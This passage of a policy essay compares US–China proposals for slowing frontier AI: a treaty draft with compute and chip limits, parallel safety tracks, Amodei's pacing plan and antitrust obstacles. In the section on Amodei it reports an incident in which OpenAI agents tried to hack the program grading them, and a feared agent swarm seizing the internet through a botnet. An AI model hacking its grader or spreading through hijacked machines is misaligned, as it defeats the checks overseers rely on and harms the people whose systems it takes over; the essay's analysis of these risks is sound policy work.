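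| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale.

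The chip rules are meant to make the compute limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, updated every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single small undeclared cluster would be of little use for evading the limits. The parties would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. The draft depends heavily on inspectors having a way to tell permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones.

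Training efficiency triples each year, which would eventually let people train dangerous AI on home computers. To address this, the parties would restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training across scattered clusters, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council could then order more monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the data centre, and the others would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its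 large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

These provisions would work much better against a third country than against either founder. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on the Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could then respond only with economic pressure or, beyond that, an attack on a nuclear power.

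The draft has also become less adequate as AI has progressed. Scher and colleagues judged it technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress could weaken it. It controls training far more tightly than the use of existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. By June 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the code in the company's own codebase, according to research that Nolan describes. A treaty drafted now would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

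They concede that no government has the political will for any of this. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty.

### The Center for American Progress proposal

In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed only an initial conversation, with no limits. American officials would open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident, take questions from the Chinese side, and then ask directly whether China was open to developing ways to pace AI.

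If China were interested, the two governments would set up a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting. They would define the kind of "genuine security threat" that should trigger a slowdown. They would also declare that research on alignment (making a model's goals match its developers' intentions) and control should be public. The two presidents would issue a joint statement on the danger.

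The definition of a genuine threat matters most, because a conditional commitment would depend on it. A post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV sought to separate genuine threats from "merely technological competition". An agent that breaks into hospitals without orders would be easy to classify as a threat. A model that designs its own successor would be harder to classify, because each government might see it as a threat in the rival's laboratory but as healthy competition in its own.

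The think tank bases its case for a shared slowdown on self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos would threaten that. In this account, Beijing worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors than about Chinese laboratories, which it thinks it can handle. The reasoning is plausible but mostly inferred. The main evidence is a July speech in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he could have said that without intending to slow AI development.

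The September summit achieved a little of what the proposal called for. It produced the incident channel and set a month for another exchange, but neither government's text mentioned pacing. Publishing safety research, another item on the proposal's list, belongs on a parallel track because it doesn't depend on a summit. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people download worldwide.

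The think tank notes that Bessent cited China's unwillingness as his reason for refusing, so a willing China might change his mind, though it admits he might still refuse. Its broader reply to critics is that there is "little downside" in talking. This is a fair answer to people who oppose the talks, but it doesn't address the objections that a slowdown would weaken America or be impossible to monitor.

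### Lost cures, policed research and a pause without an end

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI down is that people would lose whatever benefits faster progress would have brought. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some benefits and hurt industry and financial markets. They argue that current models would keep running and that the technical body could exempt medical technology from the training limits. These provisions recover only part of the loss, because a stronger general-purpose model might find treatments that no specialised one would.

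Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved ten million lives a year. The cost would be 100 million lives. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points would save the same number in expectation. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a halt would remove most of it should accept the trade. Someone who puts it at 1 percent should refuse, since even a perfect halt would save only 80 million. Both might agree entirely about the value of medicine. (Counting future generations would favour the halt much more strongly.)

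A harder objection is the power that states would gain over research, and it applies mainly to a halt. Under the MIRI draft, governments would punish forbidden work, monitor where former AI researchers are employed, and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it here as the lesser evil. Without a treaty, they argue, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made. They also cite the precedent of American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. But the courts never settled whether that rule violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb.

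The comparison with a handful of all-powerful executives persuades only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. For everyone else, the treaty would definitely create new powers to prevent one that may never exist. In China, those powers would go to a government that already watches its citizens closely. Foreign auditors looking for secret AI projects would have no reason to object if the government also used its new powers against dissidents.

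It is also unclear when the slowdown would end. One OpenAI employee signed the July petition while promising to fight a permanent pause, and the worry that a pause could become permanent is reasonable. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its ban but doesn't name anyone to judge whether they have been met. The MIRI treaty has no expiry date, and its authors expect that it might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and other conditions are met, such as strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year pause might also reduce the risk substantially, but would prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

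The treaty's voting rule makes an exit harder because both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to relax the treaty. Whichever government expected to fall behind in a renewed race would have a reason to refuse, regardless of what safety researchers had found. A conditional commitment is easier to end because the parties can set the conditions for restarting when they set the conditions for stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic had largely resumed training by September, after strengthening their safeguards. But the companies judged their own fixes, and neither government would be likely to let the other do the same.

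## The case for parallel safety tracks

With parallel safety tracks, neither government waits for the other before it acts, so they don't have to negotiate when a pause should end. Sheehan made the best-known case for this approach in July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi agreed to start talking about AI. He expects little from the two governments as partners, and said on the podcast AI Proem that he "wouldn't even say cooperation" to describe the contact he has in mind.

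### Skill before agreement

Sheehan begins with self-interest. If a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, the government of the country that built it has good reason to test for that ability, whether or not its rival tests anything. The most important decisions are therefore domestic. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he doubts that either government will reason "We do X because you've promised to do it too."

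Contact between the two countries matters because, as Sheehan accepts, even the leading scientists can't say how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Supporters of a shared slowdown conclude from this that researchers need more time. Sheehan concludes that both countries need to get better at building AI safely, and that this matters far more than agreeing to do the same things. If the two governments agreed on a safety test that didn't work, carrying it out faithfully would not make AI safer.

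The two countries could improve their safety work by sharing what they have learned about testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. The United States has done technical safety research for longer, while China has spent four years running compulsory registration and testing of models. Sheehan also thinks that future breakthroughs in safety could come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with much less compute.

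The other purpose of contact is to show each side what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing recklessly, which gives them a reason to race too. Better information reduces that pressure only if the truth is less alarming than what they assumed, and it may not be. Sheehan told AI Proem he was fairly confident that Chinese companies tested their models much less intensively than OpenAI or Anthropic did. American officials who learned the details might worry more, but they would know which gaps to raise.

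Binding agreements come last, as a bonus. Sheehan is glad that other people are working on treaties, but he isn't betting on them.

### Confidence without trust

Sheehan thinks talks between Washington and Beijing can give each side confidence that the other understands AI, its risks and the ways to reduce them. He thinks trust, in the sense of believing that the other side is telling the truth and will keep its promises, is unrealistic and also unnecessary.

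Suppose a Chinese official says that Beijing takes the risk of AI-designed pathogens "very seriously". An American can probe that claim by asking which models the Chinese have tested, what result would have stopped a release and what they would do next. Someone who has worked on the problem will have detailed answers, while others will fall back on slogans, which Sheehan parodied on the podcast as "humanity first, protect the humans, control the machines".

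Talks about testing methods don't require anyone to judge intent, while agreements that do can fail. In 2015, for example, the two governments pledged not to knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit their own companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

But an official can understand a danger and still fail to persuade their own government to act. Sheehan acknowledges that understanding does not guarantee action, and would also look closely at what the other government stands to gain. In his guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, he writes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often have little experience with foreigners or desire to meet them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes and enforces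 most of the country's AI rules, focuses largely on domestic matters. American negotiators could end up with good reason to trust their counterparts, even though those counterparts don't make the decisions.

### Why Sheehan won't trade chips for safety

Sheehan offers a rule of thumb for deciding what to share, using the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety in percent, so the ratio between the two gains is what counts. A better filter for questions about pathogens, for example, would stop more would-be attackers and turn away fewer honest biologists, which would make the model a slightly better product. If a Chinese company adopted the filter, Americans would gain much more from the added safety than they lost to a stronger competitor. If a technique added much more capability than safety, they should keep it to themselves.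 Learning to test for some dangerous abilities is close to learning to build them, and Sheehan would limit talks about those abilities to general approaches.

He would not loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety work, mainly because work done grudgingly is poor. People who test models only to satisfy a foreign government will probably run only the tests on the list. Offering concessions would also give Beijing a reason to withhold safety work until Washington offered enough. If Chinese officials are interested only in a trade, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

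Peter Salib takes nearly the opposite view of bargaining. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China to win a mutual deal. He and Sheehan disagree less than it seems, because they have different bargains in mind. A limit on the size of training runs still restricts them if a country accepts it grudgingly, but a grudging search for dangerous behaviour won't find much. Sheehan's argument is therefore a good one against bargaining for safety research, but a weak one against bargaining for a slowdown, which he sets aside because he doesn't think the two governments would agree to one.

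### How much to do together

Other supporters of the parallel approach disagree about how closely the two governments should work. MacCarthy and Schonander are among the most cautious. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), they borrow Sheehan's word "parallel" and propose a technical exchange with no negotiation and no aim of reaching a treaty "or even shared norms". Specialists would meet regularly to compare how they handle a short list of problems: cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for modest constraints on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the two sides define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, but they think it is too early for that.

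Their model is the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In their reading, this was two parallel decisions rather than a bargain, because neither president's policy depended on the other's and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. But the statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, partly because the Chinese are wary of American proposals for reducing risk and partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. If two governments need a year to announce a position they already share, keeping negotiation out of a technical exchange will be harder than it sounds.

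MacCarthy (2026), writing alone in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, made a bolder proposal. A neutral body would set safety standards, and authorised auditors would certify models against them. American law could then require companies such as Hugging Face, which distribute open-weight models, to refuse uncertified foreign models. China might copy the system or rely on it. Chinese developers who wanted American users would have to meet an American standard, even without a treaty.

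Christina Knight and Scott Singer want the governments to do more together. In their Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), they call for coordinated testing, jointly established best practices and a common baseline for a few severe dangers. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but follow shared safety standards. To protect secrets, the two countries would discuss how to look for a danger but not what they find. For example, they might compare ways of measuring whether a chatbot helps a novice synthesise a dangerous compound, using a harmless stand-in for the compound. They would not reveal which questions drew the most help from the chatbot, or discuss methods that require access to a model's inner workings.

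Knight and Singer want the common baseline that the Brookings proposal rules out. A baseline would make it easier to see who was falling short. It would also tempt each government to wait for the other to implement it first, making precautions that each could take independently depend on what the other does.

Kimmel would start with easy exchanges of information and build up to technical and political cooperation. In a poll, seven former American officials and six people from Track II dialogues or AI safety work rated twelve possible topics for the talks. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic than the former officials, who had negotiated with China. The poll can't settle much, because it had only thirteen respondents, most of them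 Kimmel's own contacts.

Some Chinese specialists have reached similar conclusions. One scholar cited in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on shared risks, including "joint or parallel" exercises. A paper from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes separating risk governance from competition over capabilities, and engaging even without trust.

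### Similar rules without talks

The two countries might also end up with similar rules without coordinating, because their experts read the same research. There is some evidence that ideas travel this way. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) covers 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. The two most popular essays probably reached more than a million readers each. About 85 percent of the Chinese pieces took no position on the essays, and only 43 percent mentioned competition between the two countries, though it was a central theme of all four essays. So Chinese readers were often getting the warning about AI without the accusations against China. Duff cites earlier research by Sheehan, which suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates and feed them into regulation.

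The rules do overlap in places. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that a Chinese standards framework singles out advanced systems at around 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, close to a marker South Korea uses. Shared vocabulary also helps, and Brookings and Tsinghua have published a joint glossary of AI terms. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li praises the glossary because each country can use it for its own purposes, but regrets that no mechanism carries its definitions into American standards.

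Knight and Singer offer the most encouraging precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes and brought many of its rules, at least on paper, into line with those of Europe and North America. China did this without a treaty requiring it, though no government thought that gene-edited babies would decide the balance of power.

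Ideas about winning the AI race spread as easily as ideas about safety. In "Situational Awareness", one of the essays in Duff's sample, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American Manhattan Project to secure dominance in AI. A Chinese official could read it and sensibly conclude that China should hurry.

### The nuclear precedents

Rival governments have made parallel arms cuts before. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, and take its short-range nuclear weapons off ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts, and the two sides then withdrew thousands of warheads. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

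Bush and Gorbachev could move fast because they were giving up weapons that had become a liability. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised the question of who might seize small nuclear weapons scattered across a collapsing country. American nuclear shells in Germany had lost their purpose as the Soviet army went home. Both sides also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by hiding a few artillery shells.

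The initiatives included no inspections, which mattered once relations worsened. American officials have long complained that Russia never completed its reductions, and they estimate that it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads.

Few people in either government regard frontier AI as a liability. The 1991 example is therefore most relevant to practices that neither country values much, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help amateurs make a pathogen. It is weak evidence of whether either country would slow development of the models it most wants. The example also partly supports the case for a shared slowdown, since Bush openly hoped for a response.

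Locks on nuclear weapons are a closer match to Sheehan's idea. Around 1960 American engineers developed coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. Knight and Singer mention this kind of American sharing as a precedent for AI.

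Openness made sense here because a lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans from a rogue Soviet officer and did little to help Moscow win a war. The Americans could also explain the idea without handing over a design. But when China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads.

AI developers have nothing as dependable as a lock to share, and their safety methods are harder to separate from the systems they make safe. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which then helped turn language models into ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products in history. Those researchers would have struggled to say beforehand which number in Sheehan's ratio was bigger.

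### What self-interest leaves undone

The main objection to parallel tracks is that self-interest produced the race, so it may not be enough to make the race safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution costs a country $3 billion and prevents $2 billion of damage at home and $2 billion in the rival country. A government that counts only its own gains will refuse, because it would lose $1 billion. If both countries took the precaution, each would pay $3 billion and avoid $4 billion of damage, but they need a deal to do this. If the precaution prevented $4 billion of damage at home, both would take it without a deal.

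Parallel tracks can therefore deliver precautions whose domestic benefits justify the effort, and there may be many of these. They will tend to miss precautions that mostly benefit other people, such as reporting accidents. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that disclosing a failure makes everyone safer, but the discloser bears the burden and may expose weaknesses to attackers. They still favour narrow cooperation without a slowdown, because both countries want to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks from spreading through shared software and supply chains.

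Slowing down is a harder case, because how much a country loses by it depends on what its rival does. Sheehan himself told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that avoiding a race may be difficult without international coordination, and the parallel approach does not directly address that difficulty.

A government also has to see the danger before self-interest can lead it to act. Just before the September summit that set up the SI Dialogue, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese AI companies think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. That would be good if they adopted the safeguards, since even one-sided research can make every country's practices safer (*Superintelligence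 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), but bad if they left the problem to the Americans and put the resources they saved into catching up.

Sheehan acknowledges that parallel tracks may prove insufficient, in which case he writes that the two countries will need to adapt quickly. He argues that they have to start somewhere and that an unrealistic goal is a bad place to start. But adapting quickly may require tools that take years to develop. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer called verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but said the science was still at an early stage. He also thought Beijing's hostility to slowing down might fade as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. By November, Zhuang and Sheehan were hearing some interest in pacing from influential members of China's AI policy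 community. Either government can fund verification research before that interest grows, since it could use many of the same tools to check on its own companies.

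## The American case for keeping the lead

Beijing has not promised any limits on AI, and nobody can yet check such a promise, so many Americans would rather rely on the existing US lead over China. They disagree about how to use it. The Trump administration wants American companies to extend the lead by building as fast as they can, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants them to use it to slow down as much as they can without letting China pass them.

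### Racing to stay ahead

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published his plan, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". He also complained of "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, Wall Street Journal). Within a day he had called the push for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" (CNA 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*) and said it benefited China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

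His officials give fuller reasons. Bessent thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Kratsios rejects global governance, which fits the administration's belief that the leading country should set the standards, since a global body would take away some of that power.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence (in the researchers' sense) first. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Amodei wants inspectors inside the laboratory, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model. No developer can recall an open-weight model, so strict rules like these would discourage American companies from publishing any. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three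 billion times in six months. Developing countries that build their software on Qwen may depend on Chinese companies for years.

Leavy is right that recall is incompatible with open weights, but his two ways to win also conflict with each other. If an American company published its best model, Chinese developers could download it, and the United States would lose much of its lead that day. The United States could instead publish weaker models and keep the strongest private, but then safety rules for the strongest models would do little harm to the open ones.

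It is also unclear what would count as winning. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count, how large an advantage has to be and how long it has to last. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, hospitals and cars. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, factories and trained crews to field a drone fleet. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Beijing's strategy as "fast follow", in which China works to catch up on chips and is most likely to dominate in applications. If so, America could build the best model and still lose to China in applications, the competition that China cares about more.

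The case for racing depends most on the claim that the dangers "won't happen". If American companies can't control what they build, the United States doesn't win by building it first. An AI system that nobody controls would threaten both countries, which weakens the reply that an American accident is still better than Chinese domination. Trump's offer of himself as the guardrail adds little protection, because a president can order a company to stop only after hearing that something is wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself missed the early signs.

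### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei fears a Chinese lead as much as Bessent does. As recently as January 2026, he thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

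Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. He was also concerned about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic had had milder incidents, and he wanted every company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

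Amodei also thinks researchers can now use extra time, which he doubts they could have done in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause. The models of that year couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying their alignment to learn about later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

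By "pacing" he means giving companies time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Training would continue. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | Who acts | What Amodei asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Outside experts with access like an employee's, who check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models |
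| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies, with China and other authoritarian states | Whatever agreement is possible, with serious attention to checking compliance |

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The approach is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

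In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry, so the administration is hostile to a slowdown but not to every precaution in his plan.

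### What the other chief executives promised

The heads of three rival companies endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reproduces their posts. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI under the name SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about 90 minutes later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was correct and the details needed work.

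Their commitments were much weaker than their agreement. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Hassabis pointed to an existing Google proposal for an industry standards body, and Musk promised nothing. None of them named a training run his company would delay or a limit on its rate of progress.

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI had postponed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman told employees that the company was considering slowing development. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic later put off its next large pretraining run (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) until at least January 2027. Each company chose its own delay and can end it at any time.

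### Why the slowdown comes with chip controls

Amodei argues that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were avoiding. If nothing went wrong, those projects would then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore favours selling China no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, cracking down on unauthorised distillation and strengthening security at American laboratories (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

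The restrictions matter a great deal to the plan, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose American companies are 12 months from a dangerous model and Chinese companies are 15 months away. The Americans can take three extra months before China gets there first. If tighter controls halve the pace of Chinese progress, China needs 30 months, and the Americans can take 18 extra months.

A slowdown that stays within the American lead can't gain more time than the lead itself. Raschka estimates that lead at about three months, far short of the year or two Amodei hopes for, though the laboratories' unreleased models may make the true lead longer. To gain that much time, either the controls have to hold China back a great deal or China has to agree to slow down. This conclusion may be too pessimistic if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because an American pause would then slow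 them too.

In early December, Amodei said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major powers joined, but he doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He preferred national regulation, chip controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards, which he thought could slow other countries as well. In an optimistic scenario, these measures would gain one or two years. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a full pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China.

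This was a little warmer than his November essay, which called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". But his doubt that a halt would last is a weaker objection than it looks, because if one or two years is the hope, a halt that collapsed after 18 months would have achieved it. A better reason for caution is that one country might secretly train a larger model while the other kept its promise. A treaty that both sides could verify would largely address that risk.

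### What tighter controls might cost

The restrictions may allow more time for the first two steps of Amodei's plan but make the third harder. Shultz objects that they inflame tensions with the country America most needs to work with on AI safety. The early signs from China were poor. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless".

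Amodei would also keep export controls in place while seeking coordination with China. If Washington will keep the controls whatever Beijing does, Beijing gains nothing on chips by agreeing to slow down. Salib's threat to throttle China works as a bargaining tool only if Washington is willing to ease off once China accepts a deal. Amodei treats the controls as protection in case there is no deal, and the same restriction can't fully serve both purposes.

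A large American lead could also frighten Beijing into acting early. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This objection applies even more to the administration's version, which seeks the same lead without offering to slow down.

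How much the damage to relations with China matters depends on whether the export controls work. If they slow China for years, American companies can take their time whether or not China agrees, and the damage may be worth it. If China gets around them, the United States will have gained only a few months and angered the partner it needs.

Amodei does see some room for a deal. Shultz reports that he told CBS News the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. That would suit both governments because neither wants the weapons, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

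### A gift to China, or too little

Amodei's plan would let American companies slow down only while they stayed ahead. Leavy's title calls the plan a gift to China, which, taken literally, leaves out this main condition. Amodei could still misjudge the lead, because American companies know their own unreleased models but have to guess at everyone else's, and a Chinese laboratory with a breakthrough has good reason to hide it. A cautious planner would therefore use only part of the lead, which would shorten an already short slowdown.

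Many of the precautions also barely slow development. An outside evaluator can read training logs without delaying the training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. But his *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) criticizes Amodei from the opposite direction.

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and its competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He therefore thinks the company is encouraging everyone to race towards superintelligence in exchange for safety practices that won't be good enough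 when they get there. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place.

Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary on the essay, doubts that the measures match the danger. Amodei's timetable supports this doubt, because a swarm that could seize the internet might arrive between March and September 2027, and Congress would have to move unusually fast to pass his legislation by then. Embedded evaluators can be in place sooner, but they can only report what they see. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but doubts that the industry can police itself. His summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which Amodei's evaluators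 cannot impose.

Amodei's November outline partly answers Karpf, since a law could punish companies that ignored their evaluators. His answer to Mowshowitz is less satisfying. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. That leaves the company to decide when its own business has become too dangerous, and competition makes that decision difficult.

### Whether Amodei's interests matter

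Amodei's critics on the left and the right agree that his fears are good for business. In July the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argued that they "conveniently crush his competition". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The company had had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf writes that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale. The shares later went on sale at $83 and closed at $91.88 on December 4. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

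None of this makes Amodei wrong. His arguments should be judged on their merits, as should those of Huang, who opposes a slowdown and sells chips that one might leave unsold. A company's interests matter more when outsiders have to take its word for something, such as how quickly AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. The same applies to Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, which Shultz calls patently untrue, citing OpenAI's own admissions. Embedded evaluators would help because they could check such claims.

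Amodei's interests also bear on the choice of remedies. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not any American company slowed down. Anthropic was already asking for tighter controls in July, two months before he proposed his slowdown, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. In a policy paper on 2028, Anthropic said the main task for America and its allies was to avoid squandering their advantage. Because the company wanted the controls first, there is reason to judge them separately from the slowdown. Someone who finds the safety argument convincing can still doubt that every restriction on a competitor is necessary for safety.

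### The antitrust problem

American competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is one of the most familiar violations. Any company may slow down by itself, but if Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to delay their next models by six months, customers could argue that they had conspired to withhold a better product.

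Such a deal may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a private group could not overrule it. Companies face less legal risk when they ask the government to act, as the July petition did, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying. A private agreement on a timetable for training runs would not have the same protection.

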